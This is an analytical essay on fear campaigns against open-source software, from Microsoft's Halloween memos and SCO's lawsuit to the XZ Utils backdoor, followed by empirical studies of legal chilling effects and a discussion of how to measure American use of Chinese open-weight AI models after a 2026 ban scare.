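The richest set of internal documents concerns open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. The best-known example is Linux, an operating system that volunteers and companies develop together. In the late 1990s, Linux began to compete with Windows NT, Microsoft's system for servers (the computers that deliver web pages, files and email to other machines).

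### The Halloween documents

In late October 1998 someone leaked a confidential Microsoft memo to Eric Raymond, a programmer and a leading advocate of open source. He added hostile notes and published it over Halloween weekend. A second memo followed within days. Raymond's *The Halloween Documents* lists eleven documents under that name, but only six are leaks. The others are his satire and rebuttals, along with a report from a Microsoft marketing event.

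In August 1998, Microsoft engineer Vinod Valloppillil wrote the first memo, now known as *Halloween Document I*. He told his colleagues that open-source projects had reached "commercial quality" and posed a direct threat to Microsoft's revenue, particularly in servers. He was impressed by how quickly their developers fixed security problems. When an attack called Teardrop appeared on the web, the Linux community had a working fix in less than 24 hours.

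Valloppillil and Josh Cohen wrote the second memo, *Linux OS Competitive Analysis* (1998), in which they called Linux a "best-of-breed UNIX" that customers trusted for critical work. (Linux is modelled on Unix, an older family of operating systems.) In Raymond's copy, *Halloween Document II* (1998), Valloppillil describes installing Linux on an old office PC that had run Windows NT. He thought simple web pages appeared at least 30 to 40% faster than before. He also found the graphics settings too hard even for many expert users, and the machine froze after he opened three browser windows, so he had to restart it. Microsoft's performance team found NT slightly faster than Linux at file and print work but described Linux as competitive.

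These are frank assessments, though an engineer who wants his managers to act on a threat has some reason to exaggerate it. Valloppillil also conceded that the evidence for the quality of open-source code was only anecdotal. Raymond responded in his notes by citing a published study of how often standard programs failed under test. The failure rate was 15 to 43% on commercial versions of Unix and 9% on Linux, but the comparison didn't include Windows.

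Valloppillil doubted that FUD would work against open source because it had what he called long-term credibility, meaning that nobody could drive it out of business in the near term. He thought the core of software FUD was customers' fear of an "evolutionary dead-end", in which a small supplier fails and leaves them with a product that nobody maintains. Open-source code remains available if its supplier fails. He quoted a customer of Apache, the open-source web server, who said he could assign one or two developers to it and maintain it himself indefinitely.

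Raymond concluded from this that Microsoft should give up on FUD. But the argument applies only to the fear of being stranded. A customer who is sure that Linux will survive may still worry that it contains a hidden flaw or that using it will lead to a lawsuit, and Microsoft and others later appealed to those worries. Similarly, a company that has downloaded an open-weight AI model can keep using it if the developer closes, so a competitor has more to gain from warning about backdoors or a future ban than about abandonment.

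Instead of FUD, Valloppillil proposed to "de-commoditize" protocols, the shared public rules by which computers exchange things like email and web pages. Because the rules were public and simple, a Linux server could do the same job as a Windows one. If Microsoft extended the rules with features that worked best with its own servers, customers who relied on those features would find it hard to switch. He wrote that this could "deny OSS [open-source software] projects entry into the market." In Salop and Scheffman's terms, Microsoft would be raising its rivals' costs, and it could do so without saying anything about those rivals.

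Microsoft (1998) replied that the memos were one engineer's assessment at one point in time, not official policy, and that any company studies its competitors. Ed Muth, a marketing manager, said that extending the protocols would give customers functions that the public standards lacked, without breaking those standards. Shankland (1998) noted in *Microsoft spins "Halloween" memos* that the company also presented the documents as proof of vigorous competition. Microsoft was then on trial for allegedly monopolising operating systems, so it had a strong reason to describe Linux as a serious competitor.

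The claim that this was one engineer's view is only partly convincing. Valloppillil thanked 20 people for their help, including Jim Allchin, who later ran the Windows business, and his last revision note mentions a printed copy for review by "PaulMa", apparently Paul Maritz, one of Microsoft's most senior executives. But he called his list of responses very superficial. The memo shows that the idea reached senior people, but not that they adopted it. Muth's defence does suggest, however, that the company saw nothing wrong with extending protocols.

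Valloppillil also listed the weaknesses of open source, under management costs, process problems and organisational credibility, but did not include insecurity. He may not have been thinking about security, since he was writing about business strategy in 1998. Still, within four years Microsoft was telling the Pentagon that open source was a security risk.

### What Microsoft learned about its own messages

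By then Microsoft had data on how people responded to its criticisms of open source. A memo leaked in November 2002 summarised a telephone survey the company had commissioned the year before. *Microsoft Memo* (Bekker, 2002) reports that interviewers spoke to people in the United States, Brazil, France, Germany, Sweden and Japan, including software developers, IT staff, business managers who made buying decisions, and people Microsoft called "issue elites". The interviewers asked open questions and read out statements Microsoft had prepared, some critical of open source and some favourable, asking how each affected the person's opinion.

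The memo concluded that messages criticising open source, Linux and its licence "are NOT effective". The weak messages included warnings that Linux might infringe patents, that nobody was accountable for it, and that its licence was "viral". That licence, the General Public License or GPL, requires anyone who distributes software built from GPL code to release the new software on the same terms. Some messages backfired on Microsoft. One was meant to hurt open source by saying that it cost about as much to own and run as commercial software, but 49% of respondents said it made them more favourable to open source, perhaps because they had expected it to cost more.

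Positive messages about open source worked very well, and about two thirds of respondents already liked Linux (78% knew at least something about it, and 86% of those liked it). When asked for the best reason to support open source, 40% chose its low total cost and 34% chose having an alternative to Microsoft.

The results are less conclusive than the memo's capitalized text suggests. The summary that Raju copied to an Indian free-software mailing list includes a warning that the samples outside the United States were "extremely small". The survey also measured what people said on the telephone, not what they bought. Someone who likes Linux may still refuse to install it in a bank because they fear what a regulator or their own lawyers will think. Hearing a claim once from an interviewer is also different from hearing it repeatedly from a salesperson, a consultant and a member of Congress.

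Even so, the memo is unusual evidence, because outsiders rarely see a company's own doubts about whether its warnings work. It also matches what Microsoft admitted publicly. *Microsoft Wages Campaign Against Using Free Software*, a December 2002 Wall Street Journal article by Bulkeley and Buckman, reports that the company conceded its opposition had sometimes backfired and said it would move to more straightforward commercial arguments.

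### Microsoft and the Pentagon

In spring 2002 Microsoft lobbied the US Defense Department about its growing use of open source. *Open-Source Fight Flares At Pentagon* (Krim, 2002) quotes a military source who described a "barrage" of contacts with the Defense Information Systems Agency and the office of the defence secretary. According to officials, Microsoft said that open source threatened security and the company's intellectual property. It argued, among other things, that open source was inherently less secure because criminals could examine the public code for flaws. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the company had urged a ban or focused on security flaws.

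John Stenbit, the department's chief information officer, described objections from Microsoft that were more about money than security. He said the company had argued that mixing free and commercial software might violate companies' intellectual property rights. It had also complained that the Pentagon was in effect subsidising its competitors by funding research to make free software more secure. If open source really endangered the military, making it more secure would be an obvious remedy, so this complaint is probably the best evidence that commercial interest drove at least part of the campaign.

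Experts disagreed about the security claim. Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University told Krim that she had never seen a systematic study showing that open source was more secure. Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University said that Microsoft's own products were the largest source of security flaws.

The information systems agency had meanwhile asked MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, how the department used open source. MITRE's *Use of Free and Open-Source Software in the U.S. Department of Defense* (2003) is based on a two-week email survey that identified 115 applications and 251 examples of their use, 44 of them in security work. MITRE concluded that a ban would quickly and seriously weaken the defences of many military groups that work on security. Among other things, these groups would lose tools for finding weaknesses in their own networks, while attackers would still have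 those tools.

A strict ban on open-source software could have covered Microsoft Office as well as Linux, because Office contained an open-source library for compressing data.

The survey was quick and informal. It counted examples rather than installations and wasn't designed to measure whether open source was more secure than the alternatives. MITRE used its judgement to estimate the effects of a ban. In Microsoft's favour, it predicted that security would suffer at first but probably improve gradually as commercial suppliers fixed their flaws.

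Microsoft also influenced the text. Bulkeley and Buckman report that the agency gave Microsoft an exclusive early look at the draft in the spring of 2002. Ira Rubinstein, a Microsoft lawyer, set out the company's objections, and Dawn Meyerriecks, the agency's chief technology officer, then asked MITRE for changes. MITRE dropped its conclusion that open source was more secure and added cautions about the GPL. The final version acknowledges Rubinstein as a reviewer but doesn't name his employer.

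This looks bad, and the agency should probably have given other interested parties the same early access. But the deleted conclusion went further than a two-week email survey could support, so a self-interested objection may have made the report more accurate. The finding about a ban, which Krim had quoted from the May draft, survived almost word for word. The published report also still praised particular products, such as the operating system OpenBSD, for low failure rates and quick security fixes.

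MITRE found that uncertainty discouraged the use of open source even without a ban. Most of the department had neither approved nor disapproved open source, which MITRE called "limbo status". Some site administrators avoided Apache only because they were unsure whether they could use it, although MITRE thought it had a better security record than the alternatives. Some developers used open source but hid it from their superiors for fear of hearing that it was "unapproved". This chilling effect may have made the military's systems less secure. However, MITRE did not trace it to Microsoft's lobbying, and an unclear policy could have caused it on its own.

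The Defense Department took years to clear up the confusion. On 28 May 2003 Stenbit issued a memo that held open source to the same security and licensing standards as commercial software (*Stenbit tells open-source users*, Washington Technology, 2003). The memo eased fears that the military might ban the GPL, according to Internet News' *Defense Department Issues Open Source Policy*. But *New DoD memo on Open Source Software* (Wheeler, 2009) explains why the department had to issue further guidance six years later. Wennergren, who signed the guidance, wrote that "misconceptions and misinterpretations" of existing rules had hampered the use of open source.

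The new guidance also caused a misunderstanding by telling programme managers to make sure their plans for supporting the software were adequate. Webster (2012), in *DoD official*, reports that some people in the military took this to forbid any open-source tool without a support contract. The Department of Defense replaced the 2009 guidance with a further memo, *Software Development and Open Source Software* (2022). Cautious officials can evidently keep a doubt going for years even when nobody is trying to spread it.

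Microsoft's allies also took the argument to Congress. In 2002 Representative Adam Smith, who received more money from Microsoft's political action committee than any other member, circulated a letter calling the GPL a threat to "innovation and security". Microsoft said its chief technology officer had met him beforehand only for informational purposes. Bulkeley and Buckman also report, citing people familiar with the matter, that Microsoft objected "vigorously" when the National Security Agency published a more secure version of Linux, but the agency kept it online.

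### Terrorists and spies

In June 2002, the Alexis de Tocqueville Institution, a small think tank in Virginia, published a paper titled *Opening the Open Source Debate*. It promoted the paper by suggesting that open-source software in government systems could help terrorists. Microsoft confirmed to Wired that it funded the institution but did not say whether it had paid for the paper.

A funding record like this shows a relationship that readers would want to know about. It doesn't refute the paper or show who had the idea, because companies often fund groups that already agree with them. The institution's later work was a better reason to distrust it. In 2004 its president, Ken Brown, questioned whether Linus Torvalds could have written the first version of Linux himself and suggested that he had drawn on Minix, an earlier teaching system. Andrew Tanenbaum, who wrote Minix and had given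 Brown an interview, publicly rejected the theory.

Green Hills Software sold a proprietary operating system for equipment such as aircraft, and competed with suppliers of Linux for defence work. In April 2004 its head, Dan O'Dowd, told a defence industry audience that Linux in defence systems was an urgent threat to national security. He argued that since anyone could contribute to Linux, foreign spies and terrorists could use false identities to slip harmful code into American weapons.

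His commercial interest was obvious, and no internal document in the public record shows whether he believed what he said. But unlike most FUD, his warning described a mechanism that others could examine. In a recent example, from November 2003, an unknown person had added two lines to a copy of the Linux source code that would have let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Developers noticed that the copy didn't match the original and removed the lines before they reached a release, so both sides could cite the incident as evidence.

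In 2008 a US government programme certified a version of O'Dowd's Green Hills system at a much higher security level than any mainstream Linux product had reached. The certification is evidence that his system had passed stricter scrutiny, but it is weaker evidence for his larger claim, because most Linux systems don't control aircraft and wouldn't be worth the cost of such a certification.

### Fear of lawsuits

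A company can also make a rival's product look dangerous by suggesting that its users will be sued. In March 2003 the SCO Group, which said it owned the rights to Unix, sued IBM for at least $1 billion, a claim it later raised to $5 billion. It alleged that IBM had put protected Unix material into Linux. In May 2003 it warned about 1,500 large companies by letter that they might be liable for using Linux, and that summer it began to offer them licences.

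SCO would not publish the code in question. When it showed a few samples at a conference in August 2003, Linux programmers soon traced them to older code that they believed Linux was entitled to use. In 2006 a magistrate judge threw out most of the items in dispute because SCO had not identified them precisely enough. SCO filed for bankruptcy in 2007, and in 2010 a jury found that another company, Novell, owned the Unix copyrights. IBM settled what remained of the case in 2021 for $14.25 million. By then, researchers had measured how the suit affected open-source projects.

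Microsoft bought a Unix licence from SCO in 2003. It also introduced SCO to BayStar Capital, which led a $50 million investment in SCO that October. In a sworn statement that IBM filed in SCO's lawsuit against it, BayStar's head, Lawrence Goldfarb, said that a Microsoft executive had assured him Microsoft would in some way guarantee BayStar's investment, and that Microsoft stopped returning his calls after he invested. Microsoft had denied having any financial relationship with BayStar, and Goldfarb had lost patience with both Microsoft and SCO by the time he made the statement. If he was right, Microsoft helped to keep the lawsuit going, but he didn't claim that Microsoft had invented SCO's case or knew it to be weak.

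In 1998 Valloppillil and Cohen wrote that the effect of patents and copyright in fighting Linux "remains to be investigated". Microsoft made its own legal claim in May 2007, when its general counsel, Brad Smith, and its head of licensing, Horacio Gutierrez, told Fortune magazine that Linux and other open-source programs infringed 235 Microsoft patents. They said the core of Linux infringed 42, its graphical interface 65, the office software OpenOffice 45, email programs 15 and other programs 68.

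Microsoft gave an exact number of patents, which made its claim sound checkable, but it did not publish the list needed to check it. According to Fortune, Gutierrez feared that open-source advocates would start to challenge the patents if he identified them. Withholding the list was a sensible legal tactic, but it meant that Linux developers could neither dispute the patents nor rewrite the code to avoid them. A customer who wanted to be safe could only pay Microsoft, buy from a company that had a deal with it, or avoid Linux.

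Microsoft's patent claim had some substance, though. Android is based on Linux, and in the following years Samsung, HTC and other makers of Android phones agreed to pay Microsoft for patent licences. Large companies with good lawyers would be unlikely to pay for worthless licences, although some may have decided that a licence was cheaper than a court case. The public first saw a list of the patents that Microsoft thought relevant to Android in 2014, when China's commerce ministry published one while reviewing Microsoft's purchase of Nokia's phone business.

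### "Get the Facts"

The commercial arguments that Microsoft had promised in 2002 were mostly about cost. *Microsoft Spins Server Stories* (Petersen, 2002), an opinion column, describes a leaked memo in which a vice president, Brian Valentine, told his sales staff to expect an "independent" report that would show customers how competitive Microsoft was in consolidating servers (moving the work of many machines onto a few). Bulkeley and Buckman mention another study, which Microsoft commissioned from the research firm IDC. It found Windows at least 10% cheaper than Linux over five years in four of five common tasks, mainly because Windows' tools made maintenance easier.

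In 2004 Microsoft based an advertising campaign called "Get the Facts" on studies of this kind. One British advertisement claimed that Linux was more than ten times as expensive to run as Windows Server 2003. It compared Linux on an IBM mainframe with Windows on a machine with two ordinary Intel processors. Most of the difference came from the hardware, and Linux could have run on the cheaper machine too. The Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising, upheld complaints that the comparison was misleading and told Microsoft to change the advertisement.

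The authority could rule on the advertisement because it made a specific, numerical claim. A statement that customers should "consider the cost elements" of Linux would have been much harder to rule on.

The overall effect of the campaigns is unclear. In the year before Bulkeley and Buckman's article, sales of servers running Linux grew by 6%, while revenue from Windows servers grew by 1%. *The Halloween Documents* (Tozzi, 2013), a retrospective in the trade press, judged Microsoft's strategy largely a failure because open source had significantly reduced the company's share of markets such as server software. But nobody knows how fast Linux would have grown without the campaigns. They may have failed completely, or they may have delayed Linux by several years in the cautious organisations that were worth most to Microsoft. The internal documents can't settle this, because the people who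 wrote them didn't know either.

### Microsoft's change of mind, and warnings that had substance

Microsoft later reversed its position. Its executives had called open source "a cancer" and un-American, but in 2014 its new chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "Microsoft loves Linux". The company joined the Linux Foundation in 2016. In 2018 it bought GitHub, the largest site for sharing open-source code, and joined a group whose members agree not to use their patents against Linux. In 2020 Brad Smith, by then Microsoft's president, said that the company, and he personally, had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

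Smith's admission is credible because it embarrassed both him and Microsoft. But the company's interests had also changed. Its growing business was renting out computing power, and many of its customers wanted to run Linux on the machines they rented. Microsoft's views in 2002 and 2020 both suited its business at the time, so neither is strong evidence about whether open source is safe.

Some of the warnings were justified. Microsoft had worried that its developers might accidentally mix GPL code into its products, and in 2009 it found that a contractor had done this in a small tool for installing Windows 7. It then had to publish the tool's source code. MITRE had also advised developers to check the licences of any code libraries they used.

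Valloppillil had also wondered how well volunteers would handle the "unsexy" work that a commercial product needs. Raymond answered that somebody, somewhere, would find almost any kind of work interesting. That evidently wasn't true for every project. OpenSSL, an open-source program that much of the internet relied on, had only one full-time developer. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read private data from the memory of a large share of the web's secure servers.

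The strongest support for O'Dowd's warning came twenty years after his speech. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan gradually became a trusted maintainer and in February 2024 published a version with a backdoor. Jia Tan hid part of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, so anyone who read the public code repository would have missed it. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands remotely through the service that administrators use to log in.

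Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who worked on open-source database software, found the XZ Utils backdoor in March 2024 because his logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He read the code and published a warning. By then the backdoor had reached only test and early versions of the main Linux systems.

O'Dowd had been right that a patient attacker with a false identity could win the trust of an open-source project. Open code helped Freund work out what was wrong, but he had noticed the problem by luck, and the backdoor might have reached millions of servers if it had gone undetected for another few weeks.

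Closed software has had the same problem. In 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that Russian hackers had planted a backdoor in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' proprietary network management product. Up to 18,000 customers, including several US government departments, had installed the updates, and the backdoor went unnoticed for months. So the XZ case shows that the danger O'Dowd described is real, but not that buying closed software avoids it. To compare the two, a buyer would need to know how often each kind of software suffers such attacks and how long they go unnoticed, which can't be learned from two cases. Warnings about backdoors in Chinese AI models are even harder to check, because reading a model's weights doesn't reveal what it will do the way reading the code showed Freund what XZ Utils would do.

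## Measured changes in behaviour when legal risk is unclear

Microsoft's memos don't show whether its warnings drove any customers away from Linux. To find out, researchers have to record what people did before and after a threat appeared and compare them with people it didn't concern. They have done this for Google users, Wikipedia readers and the open-source projects most exposed to the SCO lawsuit. The idea behind these studies comes from American law on free speech.

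### Why unclear law deters lawful conduct

The classic account of chilling effects is *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, which starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Suppose a newspaper has a true story about a corrupt mayor, and publishing it is worth $50,000 to the paper. There is a 20% chance that the mayor will sue. Defending the case would cost $200,000, and there is a 10% chance that the jury would wrongly disbelieve the paper and award the mayor $1 million. The expected legal cost of publishing is $60,000, more than the story is worth, so the paper drops a story that the law protects. If juries never made mistakes, the expected cost would be $40,000 and the paper would publish.

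Libel law is meant to discourage lies, and Schauer objected only when it also silences people who are telling the truth. Courts will always make some mistakes, and he thought punishing lawful speech was worse than letting unlawful speech go unpunished, so the rules should favour the speaker. The Supreme Court had already adopted such a rule in 1964, in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. It ruled that a public official who sues for libel must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

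Schauer's explanation of the fear also applies to a company choosing software, which faces legal bills and the possibility of a mistaken ruling. His preference between the two mistakes is harder to apply, because people who want limits on open-weight models think letting a dangerous model spread is the worse mistake, while opponents think blocking a harmless one is.

Schauer admitted that his assumptions about human behaviour were "most likely unprovable". *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) quotes this remark and several later criticisms. Vincent Blasi wrote in 1985 that the idea of chilling effects rested on "crude behavioral speculation", and in 2013 Leslie Kendrick called its empirical basis "flimsy". Daniel Solove, who accepts that chilling effects exist, pointed out that they are hard to measure because the main evidence is usually a person's own word that they kept quiet out of fear.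 Accepting that evidence in court would let anyone claim a chilling effect, but few people could supply anything better.

The U.S. Supreme Court has also been doubtful. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs said that the mere existence of the Army's system for collecting information about lawful civilian politics deterred them from exercising their rights. The Court ruled against them five to four because they had shown no objective harm and no threat of a specific future one. It followed the same reasoning in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a case about surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). The plaintiffs had spent money to avoid surveillance, and the majority treated the expense as a self-inflicted injury.

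Both rulings were about who may sue, and the judges didn't deny that fear can change behaviour. Still, a company that gives up a Chinese model because of a vague official remark would probably face the same obstacle in court. The model's developer might do better, since a lost contract is a concrete loss. But the developer would have to show that it lost the contract because of the remark, not because of the model's price or quality.

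Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that fear of a penalty only partly explains chilling effects. People who are unsure how to behave also conform to what others seem to expect of them. On this account, a hospital might avoid a Chinese model because no other hospital uses one, even if its lawyers see no risk.

If buyers fear a penalty, a clear statement that the model is lawful should bring them back. If they are copying each other, they may keep waiting for someone else to move first. Either could explain the Pentagon's long hesitation over open source, because it continued after official reassurance but some officials had also misread the rules.

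### Searches and Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the NSA. Some described PRISM, a programme that collected data from large internet companies. Searching for "dirty bomb" or reading an encyclopaedia article about one remained legal, so a sudden fall in such searches and visits would suggest that worry was keeping people away.

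In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) used Google Trends, a public tool that reports the relative popularity of search terms, to follow 282 terms in eleven countries. Independent raters had judged how sensitive each term was, including whether it might get the user into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. If surveillance worried people, searches for terms that raters linked with government trouble should have fallen more than searches for harmless ones.

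US Google searches for government-sensitive terms fell modestly after the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Catherine Tucker's summary of her paper, published in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, put the fall at about 5%. One draft of the paper gives roughly 10% for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government. Some press reports said that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a wild exaggeration of a "small but definite change".

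The evidence is less clear on whether people outside the United States reacted. StatsChat described a fall in the US but not elsewhere, while a 2015 draft that Penney quotes reports a longer-run effect on Google users abroad. Because the results vary between drafts and Google Trends doesn't show how many searches people made, the direction of the American change is more reliable than its size.

Wikipedia publishes how often people open each article, and Penney used these figures in his 2016 study. He took the words listed under "terrorism" in a Department of Homeland Security document on monitoring social media and found 48 matching articles in English, such as those on car bombs, Al-Qaeda and Pakistan. People opened these articles 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. He also asked 415 internet users to rate the topics on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 1.95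 for the chance of getting into trouble for reading about a topic, and 2.62 for the chance that they would avoid it if they knew the government was watching.

The articles averaged about 2.78 million views a month before June 2013 and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19%. These averages can't distinguish a sudden fall from a gradual decline, so Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. The gap between the lines in June gives the immediate change, a fall of over 30%, and the difference in their slopes measures any lasting change in the trend.

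The article on Hamas distorted these figures. It drew 929,000 views in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, both months when Israel and Hamas were fighting, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without it, the immediate fall was just under 25%. Views also went from growing by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures to shrinking by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

But views across Wikipedia fell by about 15% at the same time, so Penney compared the 30 most sensitive articles that remained with other groups of articles.

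| Articles | Change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | Down 26% | Turned from growth to decline |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and similar topics | Down 19%, but no clear change after a statistical correction | No clear change |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | Down 2%, within chance | No clear change |
| 26 of the most popular | Down 7%, within chance | No clear change |
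| All of English Wikipedia | Down 15% | Still growing |

Penney writes that the 19% fall in the security group (second row) was not statistically significant, but his table gives only a 1% probability of a fall that large arising by chance. The fall disappears when he corrects for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the next month's, while the fall in the terrorism group remains, at 25%. The security articles are the closest match for the terrorism articles, so the case for an immediate chilling effect depends heavily on that correction.

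The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many readers to articles about terrorism and home-made explosives, and some of the fall in June may just be those readers losing interest. The evidence for a lasting effect is a change in slope that was significant only after Penney removed the Hamas article. Removing it was reasonable, but he decided to do so after seeing the data. His figures also don't show which country readers were in or whether they found the same information elsewhere.

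The Google and Wikipedia studies make it likely that some people, probably a minority, gave up lawful reading and searching. Penney doubted that fear of prosecution could fully explain this, since nobody seems to have been punished for reading Wikipedia. If Penney is right, people may react to a warning even if it mentions no penalty.

### Open-source projects after the SCO lawsuit

Reading an encyclopaedia is very different from choosing software for a business. Wen, Forman and Graham (2013), in *The Impact of Intellectual Property Rights Enforcement on Open Source Software Project Success*, studied SCO's lawsuit over Linux, a threat much more like the ones in AI. Wen's doctoral dissertation, *The Implications of Incumbent Intellectual Property Strategies for Open Source Software Success* (2012), describes the work in more detail.

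The data came from SourceForge, then the largest site for sharing open-source projects, and ran from January 2002 to July 2003. SCO sued in March 2003, so the data cover 14 months before the suit and five months from the filing onwards. They end in July because Red Hat, a company that sells Linux, sued SCO in August, which might have changed people's minds again.

They expected projects to suffer if they worked on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where SCO said its code was. They expected the same for business software that ran only on Linux, such as gShop, a program for shop tills. SCO had made no claim against gShop, but a shop that installed it would have to replace it if Linux became unusable, so the owner had a reason to wait.

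Wen and colleagues compared the change in these projects with the change in other SourceForge projects over the same months. If downloads fell everywhere because of summer, for example, only the extra fall in the exposed projects would count. They measured users' interest by downloads and developers' activity by the number of tasks each project completed, such as fixing bugs and adding features that users had requested.

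| | Downloads compared with other projects | Completed tasks compared with other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel projects | 15% lower (about 65 projects) | 45% lower (about 21 projects) |
| Business software for Linux only | 34% lower (about 17 projects) | 86% lower (about 2 projects) |

Completed tasks on kernel projects fell by 45%, as reported in the published article. The 60% in the dissertation's summary is a misreading of the statistical model's coefficient, which is about −0.60 and converts to a percentage fall as 1 − e^(−0.60).

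The researchers tried to rule out other explanations by comparing each project with its own past and allowing for the time of year, the type of licence and the project's existing popularity. Leaving out the most popular 5% of projects hardly changed the results for downloads. They also reran the analysis as if SCO had sued three months earlier, to check whether the exposed projects were already losing ground. They then repeated the study on a 2006 patent suit against Red Hat over JBoss, its software for running business programs. Downloads fell by 13% for projects that used the disputed technique and by 16 to 17% for projects built for JBoss.

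Wen also looked at every program that ran only on Linux, including games and hobby projects, and found that downloads did not fall significantly more than elsewhere. A general loss of interest in Linux therefore does not explain the fall in downloads of business software. Businesses have more to lose from a lawsuit and more work to do if they have to switch.

Both estimates are less solid than they look. The 86% fall in developer activity is based on about two projects, so two volunteers taking new jobs could have caused it. When Wen added less active projects, the estimate dropped to about 75% and was only weakly significant. The 34% fall in downloads is better supported, but it shrinks to about 27%, again with weak significance, in the fairer comparison with business software that runs on other systems. *The Impact of Intellectual Property Enforcement on Open Source Software Adoption* (Wen,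 Forman and Graham, 2010), an earlier version of the study, estimated the fall at 37%.

In the test with a false date, downloads of kernel projects in the three months before the suit were about 16% higher than the model predicted, so some of their later fall may have been a return to normal. Downloads of the business programs were already about 18% lower than predicted. With so few projects, that gap could be due to chance, but it would also fit a decline that began before SCO sued anyone.

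The estimates may also overstate the damage because, as Wen notes, some users may have switched from a threatened project to a similar one that SCO hadn't threatened. Each switch lowers the figure for one group and raises it for the other, so the method counts it twice. The five months also include May 2003, when SCO sent its warning letters, so these data don't show how much of the fall came from the lawsuit and how much from the letters.

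The best estimate is probably that business downloads fell by about a quarter to a third, with a wide margin of error. This is good evidence that businesses avoided software because of a legal threat to something it depended on, but it doesn't show whether they were right to. Most of SCO's case later collapsed, so the shop owner who avoided gShop had probably given up a useful program unnecessarily. The download figures for those five months would have been the same if SCO had won and the owner's caution had been justified.

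Legal reassurance seems to have the opposite effect if it has real force. In 2005 IBM and a few other companies set up the Patent Commons, a pool of patents that any company could use for free in open-source software if it promised not to sue others who did. Wen followed 2,054 software start-ups from 1999 to 2009. In a given software market segment, a 10% larger pool was associated with a 1.5 to 2.9% higher rate of start-ups entering with open-source products. The increase was 3.8 to 5.6% where new products build heavily on earlier inventions.

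IBM may have pledged more patents in areas where it expected open source to grow anyway. Wen tried to control for this statistically, which makes it less likely to explain the whole result. The pledge also required IBM to give up the right to charge for those patents. A chip maker that merely says open models are safe gives up nothing, so buyers have less reason to be reassured.

### American use of Chinese models in 2026

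It is still unclear whether the talk of a ban in July 2026 changed what American companies did. The available figures cover the period before it and conflict with one another.

In December 2025, OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies, published a study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It covered 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Over the year, Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of the tokens in an average week. Their share rose from just over 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

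Large American companies used Chinese open models much less. In late 2025, Menlo Ventures, another investment firm, surveyed nearly 500 American managers who make decisions about AI. It estimated that these models accounted for about 1% of companies' use of language models through APIs. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in that number being small. Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in its own number being large, because it has invested in OpenRouter and in many start-ups that build on open models.

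Both figures could be accurate, because they cover different users. More than half of the spending on OpenRouter came from outside North America, and about half of the tokens that open models handled on the service were for role-playing and similar entertainment. Start-ups and independent developers use OpenRouter heavily, while a bank is more likely to buy a model through its existing cloud supplier.

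The gap between 13% and 1% is consistent with cautious buyers avoiding a product with an uncertain legal future. But both studies ended months before July 2026, so the July scare can't have caused the gap, and they don't show whether use fell, held or rose afterwards. Earlier warnings may have contributed, since several American states and federal agencies barred the Chinese model DeepSeek from government devices in 2025. Ordinary purchasing habits may have contributed too. The comparison also doesn't separate regulated companies from start-ups, which would require following both groups before and after the warning.

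Newer usage figures would not settle the question by themselves, even if they came from the right companies. OpenRouter's charts mostly show each model's share of total use, which can fall while the model's own use grows. If Chinese models went from 20 trillion of 100 trillion tokens one month to 24 trillion of 150 trillion a few months later, their share would drop from 20% to 16% even though their use grew by 20%.

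Growth doesn't prove that a warning failed, because use might have grown faster without it. This is a serious difficulty in July 2026, since the talk of a ban was a reaction to Kimi K3, a strong new model that many people wanted to try. If use rose by a fifth but would have risen by half without the scare, the scare had a large effect. Moonshot was also short of computing capacity and turning new subscribers away, so its sales could have stayed level even if the scare had frightened off some American customers.

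OpenRouter's figures also miss much of the use, because they don't include models that companies download and run on their own machines. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to do this, since it keeps customers' and patients' data in-house. The figures are therefore least informative about the buyers a scare is most likely to affect.

A study of July 2026 could borrow the method that Wen and colleagues used on SCO. Using open-weight models from American or European developers as the comparison group would overstate the effect of a warning, because many buyers who abandoned a Chinese model would move to them. Suppose each group handles 20 trillion tokens a week and a warning moves 5 trillion from the Chinese models to the others. The Chinese models then handle 15 trillion and the others 25 trillion. A researcher who took the difference as the effect of the warning would put it at 10 trillion,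 twice the real loss.

It would be better to compare different buyers of the same model. American companies had more to fear from an American ban than companies in, say, Brazil, while the quality and price of Kimi K3 were much the same in both places. If use had grown at the same rate in both places before the scare, but grew more slowly in America from that week on, the scare would be a likely cause. Researchers could then make the same comparison between American banks and start-ups. Based on the break-even calculation, banks would react more strongly because a ban would cost them more.

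The second comparison could mislead because a start-up can change models in an afternoon, while a bank may spend many months approving one. If a bank's managers cancelled a plan to adopt a Chinese model after a warning, its usage would not change in the following weeks, because it wasn't using the model yet. A researcher would need evidence of plans as well as usage, such as records of which models a bank's risk committee considered and rejected.

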